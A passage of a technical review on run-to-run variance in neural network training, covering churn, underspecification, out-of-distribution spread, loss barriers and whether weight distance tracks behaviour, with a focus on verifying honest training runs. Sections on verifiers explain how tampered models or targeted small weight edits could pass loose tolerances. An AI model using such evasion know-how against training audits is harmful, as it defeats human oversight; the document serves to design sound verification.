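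The mismatch also means that only some of Jordan's results extend to numerical noise alone. Accuracy is still stable, because rounding alone can't produce more variance in true accuracy than rounding and seeds together. But churn does not equal error in general, since the two were equal in the noise-only ResNet-14 runs and unequal in the noise-only ResNet-32 runs.

### Is the variance harmless?

The full title of the first version of Jordan's paper describes variance between runs as "Harmless and Inevitable". Jordan calls it harmless because repeated runs produce models with almost the same expected accuracy on new data from the same distribution. The word is fair for a developer choosing between runs, who has little reason to search for a lucky seed or worry about an unlucky one. Jordan qualifies the claim because true accuracy varied considerably more on some kinds of unfamiliar images,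 and the revised title drops "Harmless".

An individual's prediction can change between runs even when overall accuracy does not. In Jordan's 128-epoch experiment, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the images. If the inputs were medical scans, about 5,200 of every 100,000 patients would get a different result from a second model of the same quality. If a patient's scan were like the first of Jordan's two images, 36.2% of possible models would classify it correctly. If the hospital's model gets it wrong, it will make the same mistake each time it is given that scan.

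Arguably, the variance does not make these patients worse off. Before training, each patient's chance of a correct result is the same for every run, and replacing one run with another helps about as many people as it hurts. On this view, the harm comes from the errors, and deterministic training would make each patient's result repeatable but no more likely to be correct.

This reply is right about the average, but it doesn't justify ignoring churn. If two equally accurate models disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, and the hospital could ask a doctor to look at the scan. Accuracy alone would never identify that patient. Letting many runs vote is a less complete remedy. The vote would almost always be right on a scan that 60.7% of runs get right, but almost always wrong on one that only 36.2% get right if a larger share agreed on another answer.

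## Differences that appear on unfamiliar data

Jordan's well-trained models had almost equal true accuracy when the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. Runs can differ much more on data from a different distribution. In one study, language models scored within about a point of each other on a standard test but up to 66 points apart on one type of unfamiliar sentence.

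### What the training data leave open

Training constrains a model's behaviour only where it affects the training loss. For example, a simple image classifier might multiply each pixel's brightness by a weight and add up the results. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its brightness is 0, so its weight has no effect on the loss and the gradient never changes it. Unless the training recipe shrinks unused weights, the weight keeps its random starting value. Two runs with different starting values can then disagree on an image with a bright corner, even if they agree on every image with a black one.

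D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknown parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

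β − 1/D.

Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. A β of 1.2 with a D of 1 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.25 with a D of 20. But the model's equations give a peak with about 1.5% of the population ill in the first case and 48% in the second. A program that fits the parameters by gradient descent will settle on one pair or another depending on its starting value of D.

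D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Underspecification produces flaws that vary from run to run, unlike the better-known problem of misleading training data. As an example of misleading data, they mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so we would expect every run to rely on them.

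### A thousand ImageNet models

To measure this variation, Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet with different seeds and tested each on five sets of images (*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*). The models averaged 71.0% accuracy on the ordinary validation set. The standard deviations below are distribution-wise, meaning they exclude variation caused by the test set's finite size.

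| Test images | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new images meant to match the originals) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings and positions) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (includes many sketch-like images) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

If accuracy on drawings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.257 points, two runs will differ by 0.29 points on average, compared with 0.04 on the validation distribution. About one pair in 170 will differ by more than a point. Fifty runs make 1,225 pairs, so they will usually include at least one gap that large, as Jordan points out.

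A one-point difference in accuracy is small but real. A run that is better at drawings also tends to do better on new drawings, unlike a run that scored well on the validation set by luck.

A model's accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar image was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the others. The highest R² was 0.14, between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, probably because both contain sketches. R² was below 0.01 for every other pair of test sets. The low values for the validation set are less informative, because only about 8% of the variance in its scores reflects real differences between models. Its R² with any other set could therefore hardly exceed 0.08.

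### A hundred language models that agree on the standard test

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

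The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. On MNLI's own held-out examples, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time, a churn of 6.9%. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This usually works on ordinary text but fails on the pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy on five types of pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

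| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Independent errors could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only in a test with fewer than nine examples. HANS has far more examples of each type, so answers to similar sentences must change together from one run to another. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful runs used sentence structure, while the others treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words.

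The runs differed substantially on only some of the unfamiliar data. All of them failed on passives, and nearly all did well on pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer. They differed most on pairs where some runs had learned not to rely on the shortcut and others had not. The average run still scored below 50% on those pairs, worse than guessing, which means that many of the differences are between poor and very poor models.

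McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good solutions, and that the initial weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. They expected more variation if pretraining were repeated too.

### Corrupted photographs and an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, varying the seed and the method of setting the initial weights. They tested the models on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation images. The table shows average accuracy and standard deviation across runs, with each corruption at its strongest level.

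| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |

On pixelated images, the accuracy of two ResNet-50s would typically differ by 2.7 points, although their average accuracy is 19.7%. The standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points. Independent errors on 50,000 images could produce at most 0.22 points, so the variation reflects real differences between the models. More pretraining did not reliably reduce this variation. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50, but its accuracy varied more between runs when the contrast changed.

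Churn also rose, with two ResNet-50s disagreeing on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. This is weaker evidence than the spread in accuracy, because the models' error rate was also about three times as high on ObjectNet. Churn was 66% of the error rate on ImageNet and 69% on ObjectNet, so it rose roughly in proportion to the error rate.

Clinics use different cameras, so the medical case partly addresses the objection that the strongest corruptions are artificial and that nobody would use a classifier that is right 20% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the initial weights for fine-tuning. They then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

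Each model's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007). But only 287 test images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. If errors were independent, the smaller sample alone would make the standard deviation about 3.6 times as large. The statistical test allows for uncertainty in the two estimates, but it is unclear whether it removes the effect of sample size.

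The models' predicted probabilities are better evidence. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of the ten models by checking how often patients assigned a given probability of disease actually had it. The results were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could therefore get different risk estimates from two models that had looked the same in tests on the familiar cameras.

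Such variation also makes it harder to show that one medical model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical test for medical-imaging models and uses simulations to work out how much more evidence a claim of superiority then needs.

### Differences that appear only after further training

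The unfamiliar situation can also be a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on text about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The models never saw the coordinates. The runs differed only in their initial weights and data order, and their final losses were all within a 5% band.

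The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each training question used four cities, either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. On new questions of the same kind, the median model was 89% accurate. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss was little help in finding the models that did best on mixed questions. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the top 15.

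Greater agreement on familiar text did not close the gap either. When Yang and Park trained two weak models to imitate the output probabilities of a strong one, agreement on the most likely next token rose from 81% to 83–84%. After fine-tuning, the weak models still scored only 7% on mixed questions. When trained to copy the strong model's internal activations instead, they scored 27% and 28%.

### Would numerical noise alone do the same?

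All of these experiments varied deliberate randomness. The table sorts them by what differed between runs.

| Study | What varied | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, ImageNet | All seeds | Standard deviation 0.034 points | 0.257 points on drawings |
| D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 | All seeds | Standard deviation 0.1 points | 2.4 points on pixelated images |
| D'Amour and colleagues, retinal images | Initial weights for fine-tuning | Similar probabilities | Different probabilities on a new camera |
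| McCoy and colleagues | Classifier's initial weights and data order | 83.6–84.8% accuracy | 0–66% on swapped subjects and objects |
| Yang and Park | Initial weights and data order in pretraining | Losses within 5% | 7–50% on mixed questions |

Recent studies of safety-related behaviour also varied the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generated its answers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found large differences between seeds in how often researchers could prove that small changes to an input would not change a network's answer.

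No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested runs that differ only in numerical noise on a standard shifted test set such as ImageNet-Sketch or HANS. The closest study is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which includes same-seed reruns of a language model and compares their loss on eleven held-out sets. Kwok and colleagues studied how tiny disturbances separate otherwise identical runs, but they compared weights, internal activations and the loss at points between the trained models in weight space.

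As on familiar data, rounding alone cannot cause more variance in true accuracy than rounding and seeds together. If Jordan's runs contained ordinary numerical noise, noise-only reruns of his recipe should therefore have a standard deviation of at most about 0.257 points on drawings, averaged over seeds. How close they would come to that limit is an open question.

The one-bit result suggests that numerical noise alone could make runs differ nearly as much on unfamiliar data as changing every seed does. After long training, changing one bit of one weight separated ResNet-14s about as much as changing every seed. Runs that differ this much on familiar images probably do on unfamiliar ones too. Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well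 its data order would do with other initial weights. If success depends on the exact path of training, rounding could change it too.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller spread. Fixing the seeds halved churn for the ResNet-32, so its initial weights still influenced the finished model. That influence could be stronger on unfamiliar data. In the example of the black corner pixel, noise-only runs would all have the same leftover weight, while runs with different seeds would not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed logistic regression and found that models trained from scratch depend more on their starting weights when test inputs lie outside the range of the training data. Jordan sees his ImageNet results as support for this theory. If dependence on starting weights is the main cause of the spread, fixing the seed would remove much of it.

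Fine-tuning might also be too short for rounding errors to grow. McCoy and colleagues trained for only three epochs, and they gave each run a new classifier, a much larger disturbance than a rounding error.

*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compared 50 same-seed runs with 50 different-seed runs, all on CIFAR images. The standard deviation of accuracy in the same-seed runs was 74% of that in the different-seed runs. With 50 runs in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 95%. This ratio is for familiar data, and it could be different on drawings or unusual sentences.

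A direct test would repeat Jordan's ImageNet training many times with each of several fixed seeds, using ordinary GPU software, and evaluate every model on the same familiar and shifted test sets. It would then compare the spread within each seed with the spread between runs with different seeds. Using several seeds would guard against one that happened to be unusually stable. A few runs with deterministic software should give identical models, which would confirm that nothing else had varied.

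HANS would be an easier place to start, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from scratch. If noise-only runs varied as much as McCoy's, their accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects would have a standard deviation near 17 points, and even ten reruns would distinguish that from a standard deviation of one or two points. Large numbers of noise-only runs are possible in principle, since Shanmugavelu and colleagues completed 1,000, though with a very small network.

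### What a verifier can miss

A verifier comparing two of McCoy's models on MNLI could accept them as equivalent even if one recognises most cases in which swapping the subject and object changes the meaning and the other recognises none. Both models are about 84% accurate on MNLI, and they disagree on about 7% of examples, which is normal for this recipe.

Adding unfamiliar inputs helps a verifier only if the verifier separately measures how much honest runs differ on them. With different seeds, the gap between two honest runs on swapped subjects and objects has a standard deviation of about 24 points. A tolerance wide enough to pass nearly all honest runs would be about 50 points, and most tampering would pass too. The missing experiment, which would test noise-only reruns on HANS, is worth running because if those reruns agreed closely, a verifier who knew the original seeds could use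 a much tighter tolerance.

The verifier also has to choose which unfamiliar inputs to test, and results for one kind may not hold for another. Across the ResNet-50s, the standard deviation was 0.3 points on brighter images and 2.4 on pixelated ones. On HANS, a verifier who tested only passive sentences would conclude that all 100 models were alike.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest stating explicitly how a model should behave, then designing a test that could show the statement to be false. They did this for BERT models that score how similar two sentences are. The scores should not link a profession with one sex, so they compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. Only someone who already cared about gender associations would have thought to run this test. The models, trained with different seeds for pretraining, fine-tuning or both, did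 similarly well on the ordinary test, where the correlation between their scores and human ratings was 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The verifier should also choose the tests before seeing the models. Otherwise, it could search for a shift in the inputs that makes almost any two honest runs look different. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with random first-layer weights. They showed that someone who knows those weights can find a small shift in the inputs that triples the network's error but barely affects another network that is just as accurate on familiar data.

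## Whether distance between weights tracks difference in behaviour

A verifier can compare two models' weights without choosing any inputs, whereas comparing outputs requires choosing inputs, and a poor choice can miss a large difference. But weight distance is not enough on its own, because models with similar weights can behave differently and models with very different weights can behave alike. A network with two hidden units is enough to show why.

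### Same function, different weights

Suppose a network takes a number x and computes

y = 1·relu(2x) + 3·relu(−x).

The first hidden unit has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 and 3. The output is 2x when x is positive and −3x when x is negative.

Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, apart from rounding, because the same terms are added in a different order. But the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 1, 3) to (−1, 2, 3, 1). The entries differ by 3, 3, 2 and 2, so the weight distance is √(9 + 9 + 4 + 4) = √26, or about 5.1. A network whose weights are all zero is closer to the original, at a distance of about 3.9, even though it outputs 0 for every input. A layer with 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ such orderings.

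Rescaling can move the weights even further. Since relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, we can multiply a unit's input weight by 100 and divide its output weight by 100 without changing the function. The first term becomes 0.01·relu(200x), and its input weight has moved by 198. Larger factors can move the weights arbitrarily far. Transformers can also have symmetries that rotate a layer's internal coordinates. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), these orthogonal changes preserve the function, just as reordering does.

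Conversely, a tiny change to the weights can alter the outputs for a chosen range of inputs. A third unit, relu(1000x − 100,000), has no effect if it is added with an output weight of 0. Changing that weight to −0.003 leaves the output the same for any x up to 100. Above 100, the output becomes 300 − x, which is negative for every x over 300, where the original was positive. If the sign of y decides between "yes" and "no", a weight distance of 0.003 has reversed every decision above 300. A test set of inputs between −100 and 100 would show no churn.

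A small distance does guarantee similar outputs under one condition. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if the output on any input changes by at most L per unit of weight distance, then

average difference in outputs ≤ L × weight distance.

The guarantee is only useful if L is small. In the example, the output at x = 1,000 changes by 900,000 per unit of the altered weight, so changing that weight by 0.003 moves the output by 2,700, from 2,000 to −700.

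In real networks, too, the same distance between weights can correspond to different changes in outputs. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked both during training. A weight change of the same size usually changed the outputs more in early epochs than in later ones. Distance from the initial weights rose with the change in outputs, but the distance between weights in consecutive epochs was negatively correlated with the change in outputs for most of training.

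### Measuring the gap between two runs

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues applied several measures to the same pairs of networks. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly disturbed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with identical batches and augmentation, using deterministic arithmetic. Undisturbed copies ended up identical, so any difference must have come from the disturbance. The disturbance imitates a single rounding error, although these are not noise-only runs.

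The main network was a ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps to about 89% accuracy. The disturbances ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the scale of the initial random weights. Some followed the gradient of one extra batch, a direction that training might plausibly take, and others were random. For smaller disturbances, the researchers altered only a fraction of the weights, down to a single one, which they estimated to be a change well below hardware noise.

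Their simplest measure was weight distance, without the scaling to length 1 that Zhuang and colleagues use.

The loss barrier measures what happens between two models. If their weights are θ and θ′, the weights αθ + (1 − α)θ′ define a network on the straight line between them, with α running from 0 to 1. Kwok and colleagues computed the training loss at 11 evenly spaced values of α and compared each with a weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

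barrier = largest value of [ loss(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α·loss(θ) − (1 − α)·loss(θ′) ].

If both models have a loss of 0.1 and the highest loss on the straight line between their weights is 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. Two models with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected, which suggests that they lie in the same valley of the loss.

Reordering units can also create a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Halfway between the small network above and its swapped copy, both input weights are 0.5 and both output weights are 2. This midpoint network still outputs 2x for positive inputs, but it outputs 0 for negative inputs, where the two originals output −3x, so its loss is higher.

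Researchers try to correct for this with permutation alignment. An algorithm searches for the order of units in the second model that brings its weights closest to those of the first, and the researchers measure the barrier again. In the small example, alignment would reduce both the distance and the barrier to zero. In a large network the search is only approximate, so the remaining barrier is an upper limit on the barrier under the best ordering. Kwok and colleagues don't report weight distances after alignment, because alignment generally reduces them only slightly.

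The remaining measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares internal activations. The researchers ran 1,000 inputs through both models and recorded the output of the last block of layers before the final prediction. For each model, they made a table of how similar the activations were for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how well the two tables match, and the researchers converted it to an angle, from 0 degrees for a perfect match to 90 degrees for no similarity. Reordering the units doesn't change the tables, but rescaling a single unit does, so a difference in activations doesn't prove a difference in outputs.

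None of these measures counts changed predictions, so they provide only indirect evidence about churn.

### What a small disturbance changed

A disturbance of only 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier, and so did altering one weight. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training (after about 125 steps). Halfway through, only disturbances of 10% still produced a barrier.

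The sharp fall in sensitivity happened during warm-up, the first 2% of training, when the learning rate was still rising. A falling learning rate therefore can't explain it, although it may explain the decline that Liu and colleagues saw late in their language-model runs.

Weight distance did not grow exponentially, although a simple linear model of training predicts that it would. The curves for disturbances of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. This fits the saturation in the one-bit study, where a tiny change eventually had as much effect as a large one.

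Alignment did not lower the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues conclude that the disturbed networks had probably learned different functions, rather than the same function with its units in a different order. The alignment algorithm may instead have missed a better ordering. *BUMP* (2026) notes that Git Re-Basin, a well-known family of alignment methods, at first worked only on networks with layer normalization that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. However, Kwok and colleagues point out that alignment does somewhat reduce barriers between networks with different initial weights, though it did not for their pairs, which started from the same weights. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar activations, which suggests that the differences are real.

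For the ResNet-20, barriers were higher when the weights were farther apart. A wider, shallower network was more stable, as was a network with a longer warm-up, but even with both changes, disturbances at the start of training still produced a barrier. The effects of batch size and weight decay are less clear, because the main text and the appendix contradict each other on both.

### Large distances without a barrier

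Fine-tuned models could end up far apart with almost no barrier between them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. In another, they did the reverse. The table shows results for the latest pretrained checkpoint, with each distance averaged over two runs.

| Fine-tuning | Disturbance applied after | Final distance, 0.001% disturbance | Final distance, 1% disturbance | Highest barrier |
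|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 1 step | 39.4 | 40.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 38.0 | 38.2 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 1 step | 68.0 | 70.7 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 2,000 steps | 64.1 | 65.5 | 0.00 |

Making the disturbance a thousand times larger increased the final distance by at most 4%, so a verifier who saw a distance of 40 could not tell whether a rounding-sized error or a far larger disturbance had caused it. The models in the second experiment were also about 1.7 times as far apart as those in the first, but there was almost no barrier between models in either experiment.

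One possible explanation is that connected models share the strongest parts of their weight matrices and differ in the weak ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined top singular vectors, the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. As the researchers added larger random disturbances during training, the final models stopped agreeing on these directions, and barriers appeared between the models at the same time. The researchers speculate that averaging two connected models keeps the strong directions they share and cancels weaker ones that matter little. Differences in those weaker directions could still add up to a large distance between the weights.

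Greater distance still went with higher barriers across the ResNet-50 runs as a whole, as it had for the ResNet-20. The link was weak or absent for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and for copies of BERT, which showed almost no correlation on two of five language tasks. It was clearer for OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, when fine-tuned on maths problems. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the relationship may appear only in smaller models, but OLMo-1B was the largest they tested.

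More pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. On two of the BERT tasks, fine-tuning from the final pretraining checkpoint, at 2 million steps, led to higher barriers than fine-tuning from the checkpoints at 20,000 and 200,000 steps. A verifier therefore can't assume that heavy pretraining will make honest fine-tuning runs end close together.

Two training runs can have no barrier between them and still show churn. Pairs without a barrier had different activations, and Kwok and colleagues point out that linearly connected networks can perform differently on individual examples.

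### When does noise stop mattering?

Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity fell sharply within the first 0.5% of training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, however, Summers and Dinneen found that the final models varied nearly as much when the randomness began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and that starting it later reduced the variation only gradually. They concluded that the beginning of training is not particularly sensitive. The two studies introduced different disturbances and measured different things, so their findings may not contradict each other.

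In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network to a chosen step, made two copies, and trained each with a different data order and augmentation. When they split a ResNet-20 at the start, error along the straight line between the finished copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. When they split it after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, the error barely rose. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet had to train for longer before the split, about 20% of training, to get this result. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two CIFAR-10 networks with a full training schedule after the split, and the results were indistinguishable from the originals.

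| Study | Network | Disturbance | Measure | When the effect fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | One small change | Barrier in training loss | Sharply by 0.5% of training |
| Frankle and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | New data order and augmentation from the split onwards | Barrier in test error | Almost to zero by 3% |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | New seed for one source, from a chosen epoch onwards | Standard deviation of accuracy | Gradually, still nearly full at 10% |

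A single disturbance is weaker than noise that continues to the end of training, and it gave lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues compared the two directly. But this doesn't resolve the conflict, because Frankle and colleagues also used continuing noise and found almost no barrier after 3% of training.

The choice of measure probably matters more. A barrier shows whether two models ended up in different valleys, whereas the standard deviation of accuracy reflects how many individual answers vary, even within one valley. Early training could determine which valley a run reaches, and later noise could still affect where in the valley it stops. If so, the results are compatible, but none of these studies applied both measures to the same late-starting runs.

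*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, copies of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 shared their data order up to a chosen epoch. Copies that split fairly early had no loss barrier between them, but the curvature of the loss still varied along the line between their weights. This variation persisted for later splits than the barrier did, so runs may still settle into separate regions after the barrier has gone.

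The standard deviation of accuracy is also not very sensitive to a fall in churn. If errors are independent, it is proportional to the square root of the number of images that only one of two runs gets right. Reducing that number by a fifth would lower a standard deviation of 0.25 points to 0.22, which is hard to detect with error bars of about 0.02. Churn could therefore have fallen noticeably by epoch 50 in Summers and Dinneen's experiment without a clear change in their measure. A fall by half would have lowered the standard deviation to 0.18, which would have been easier to detect.

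The pattern may also differ for language models. In three runs by Liu and colleagues, the most sensitive of the checkpoints they compared were at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500 of 5,000, well after the early phase in the image experiments. They disturbed the weights only once and replayed the same batches, so continuing noise can't explain the result. They did not report barriers, so it is unclear whether the disturbed runs ended in different valleys.

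A verifier usually cares more about how many predictions change than about which valley a model is in, so low barriers after the first few hundred steps do not justify ignoring numerical noise later in training. None of these image experiments reports how much churn results when numerical noise is the only difference between runs and starts late.

### Does distance measure divergence in function?

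Zhuang and colleagues write that weight distance "indicates the divergence of each run in function space". Their comparison of chips offers some support for this, because TPUs lowered both churn and weight distance but not the standard deviation of accuracy.

However, this comparison is between averages for different chips. Removing a source of noise can lower both churn and distance even if distance doesn't predict well how much a particular pair of models will disagree. Testing whether it does would require comparing models trained in the same way on the same chip, to see if the pairs with the most distant weights also disagree on the most images.

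Different initial weights make distance even harder to interpret. Two unrelated random lists of millions of weights, each scaled to length 1, are about 1.41 apart before training starts, while noise-only runs start at a distance of zero. Some of the initial gap may remain at the end in weights that barely affect the outputs, like the weight for the black corner pixel in the earlier example. On ImageNet, runs that differed only in algorithmic noise started from different weights but had almost the same churn as noise-only runs.

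Kwok and colleagues argue that reordered units are unlikely to explain why runs with the same initial weights diverge, but the fine-tuned ResNet-50s show that distance between weights can be uninformative even without reordering. The claim that this distance indicates how far models differ in behaviour is therefore too strong for finished models.

### Short segments from a shared checkpoint

Weight distance is more useful when two runs start from the same checkpoint and train briefly on the same batches. Each hidden unit starts with the same role in both runs and has little time to change it, so symmetries should contribute little to the distance. Runs that differ only in numerical noise also have less time to separate, so a large gap is more suspicious. Proof-of-learning schemes, which let an auditor repeat parts of a training run, therefore apply distance thresholds to short segments.

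Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this use. When they disturbed saved states of their small language model, they measured both weight distance and churn. The distances below are relative to the size of the undisturbed model's weights.

| Starting checkpoint | Relative weight distance after 1,000 steps | Churn in the most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.39–0.40 | about 27% |
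| Step 4,000 | below 0.015 | 1–1.5% |

Here distance and churn ranked the two checkpoints in the same order. One threshold would not work for the whole run, because a threshold loose enough to pass honest reruns from step 2,000 could allow at least 26 times the normal distance from step 4,000. A verifier can't rely on a fixed schedule either, because sensitive checkpoints came at different steps in different runs. It would have to repeat honest segments from each checkpoint to find the noise floor there, and keep those segments short so that the floor stays low.

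The verifier should also compare optimizer states. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, stores running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to choose each step. Two checkpoints can have identical weights, and therefore a distance of zero, but different averages. Liu and colleagues found that disturbing only the averages separated the two runs' later updates about as much as disturbing the weights did.

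Even over a short segment of training, the distance between weights can shrink while the difference in behaviour grows. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a mixture of the optimizers Adam and Muon, the relative weight distance fell about sixfold, from 0.000224 to 0.000036, but the difference between the models' output probabilities grew. These distances were all tiny, so weight distance might still catch large departures from honest training.

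Only a distance of exactly zero guarantees that two finished models with the same architecture define the same function. A large distance can result from numerical noise in training or from a symmetry that leaves the function unchanged. A small distance is more reassuring if the difference is accidental than if someone chose it, because rounding errors are not aimed at particular outputs. A dishonest trainer can look for the few weights that control the answers they want to change, as in the 0.003 edit to the small network.

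## Language models retrained or rerun with the same seed

Most of the noise-only runs described so far trained image classifiers. Unlike those classifiers, a single trained language model can write different texts in response to the same prompt. Two language models may therefore disagree because training gave them different weights, because rounding affected the text during generation, or both.

### Repeating a published pretraining run

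*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes several attempts to repeat the pretraining of published language models with the original seed. The original models come from DataDecide, a collection that the research institute Ai2 trained on 25 different datasets. The researchers rebuilt the training settings from Ai2's code but could not match the GPU type or the exact software versions.

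They confirmed that their initial weights were identical to Ai2's. To check the data order, they used the fact that a language model has lower loss on text it has just trained on. An early Ai2 checkpoint's loss on the batches it should just have seen was about 0.30 lower under the rebuilt order than under any other.

The researchers started with a model of 150 million parameters. Its perplexity on eleven held-out sets differed from the published run's by as much as 4.7% during training, and by 2.0% on one set at the end. They had predicted that the difference would stay within 1% on every set throughout training.

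To check whether they had made a mistake, they trained the model again for 7,500 steps on their own machines. The largest gap between their own two runs ranged from 2.6% to 15.6% over those steps, compared with 2.1% to 4.5% between their first run and Ai2's. The mismatch with Ai2 was therefore no larger than ordinary numerical noise. The 1% tolerance was smaller than that noise, so a verifier who used it would have rejected an honest rerun.

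### How quickly two runs separate

The researchers next trained a billion-parameter model three times for 100 steps, twice on one machine and once on another with the same type of GPU. After one step, the runs already differed in at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights, and the distance between them was 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights. By step 100, the distance had grown roughly 7,600-fold, an average of about 9% per step, to about 2% of the size of the weights. Using another machine made almost no difference (2.0% instead of 1.9%).

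The training log printed the loss to only four digits, so it did not show the earliest differences between the runs. The printed values first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26. One possible source of the noise is the gradient computation in attention, but the experiment does not isolate it.

Two complete reruns of the billion-parameter model followed, each taking 69,369 steps and about 745 GPU-hours. They ended 1.32 apart in relative weight distance, and each was 1.34 from Ai2's original. Published runs with different seeds were 1.42 apart, about as far apart as unrelated lists of weights. The reruns separated mostly early in training. After 2,500 steps, less than 4% of the total, they were already about 85% as far apart as runs with different seeds.

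The scores barely differed. The table also includes two partial reruns, which shared only one source of algorithmic noise with the original.

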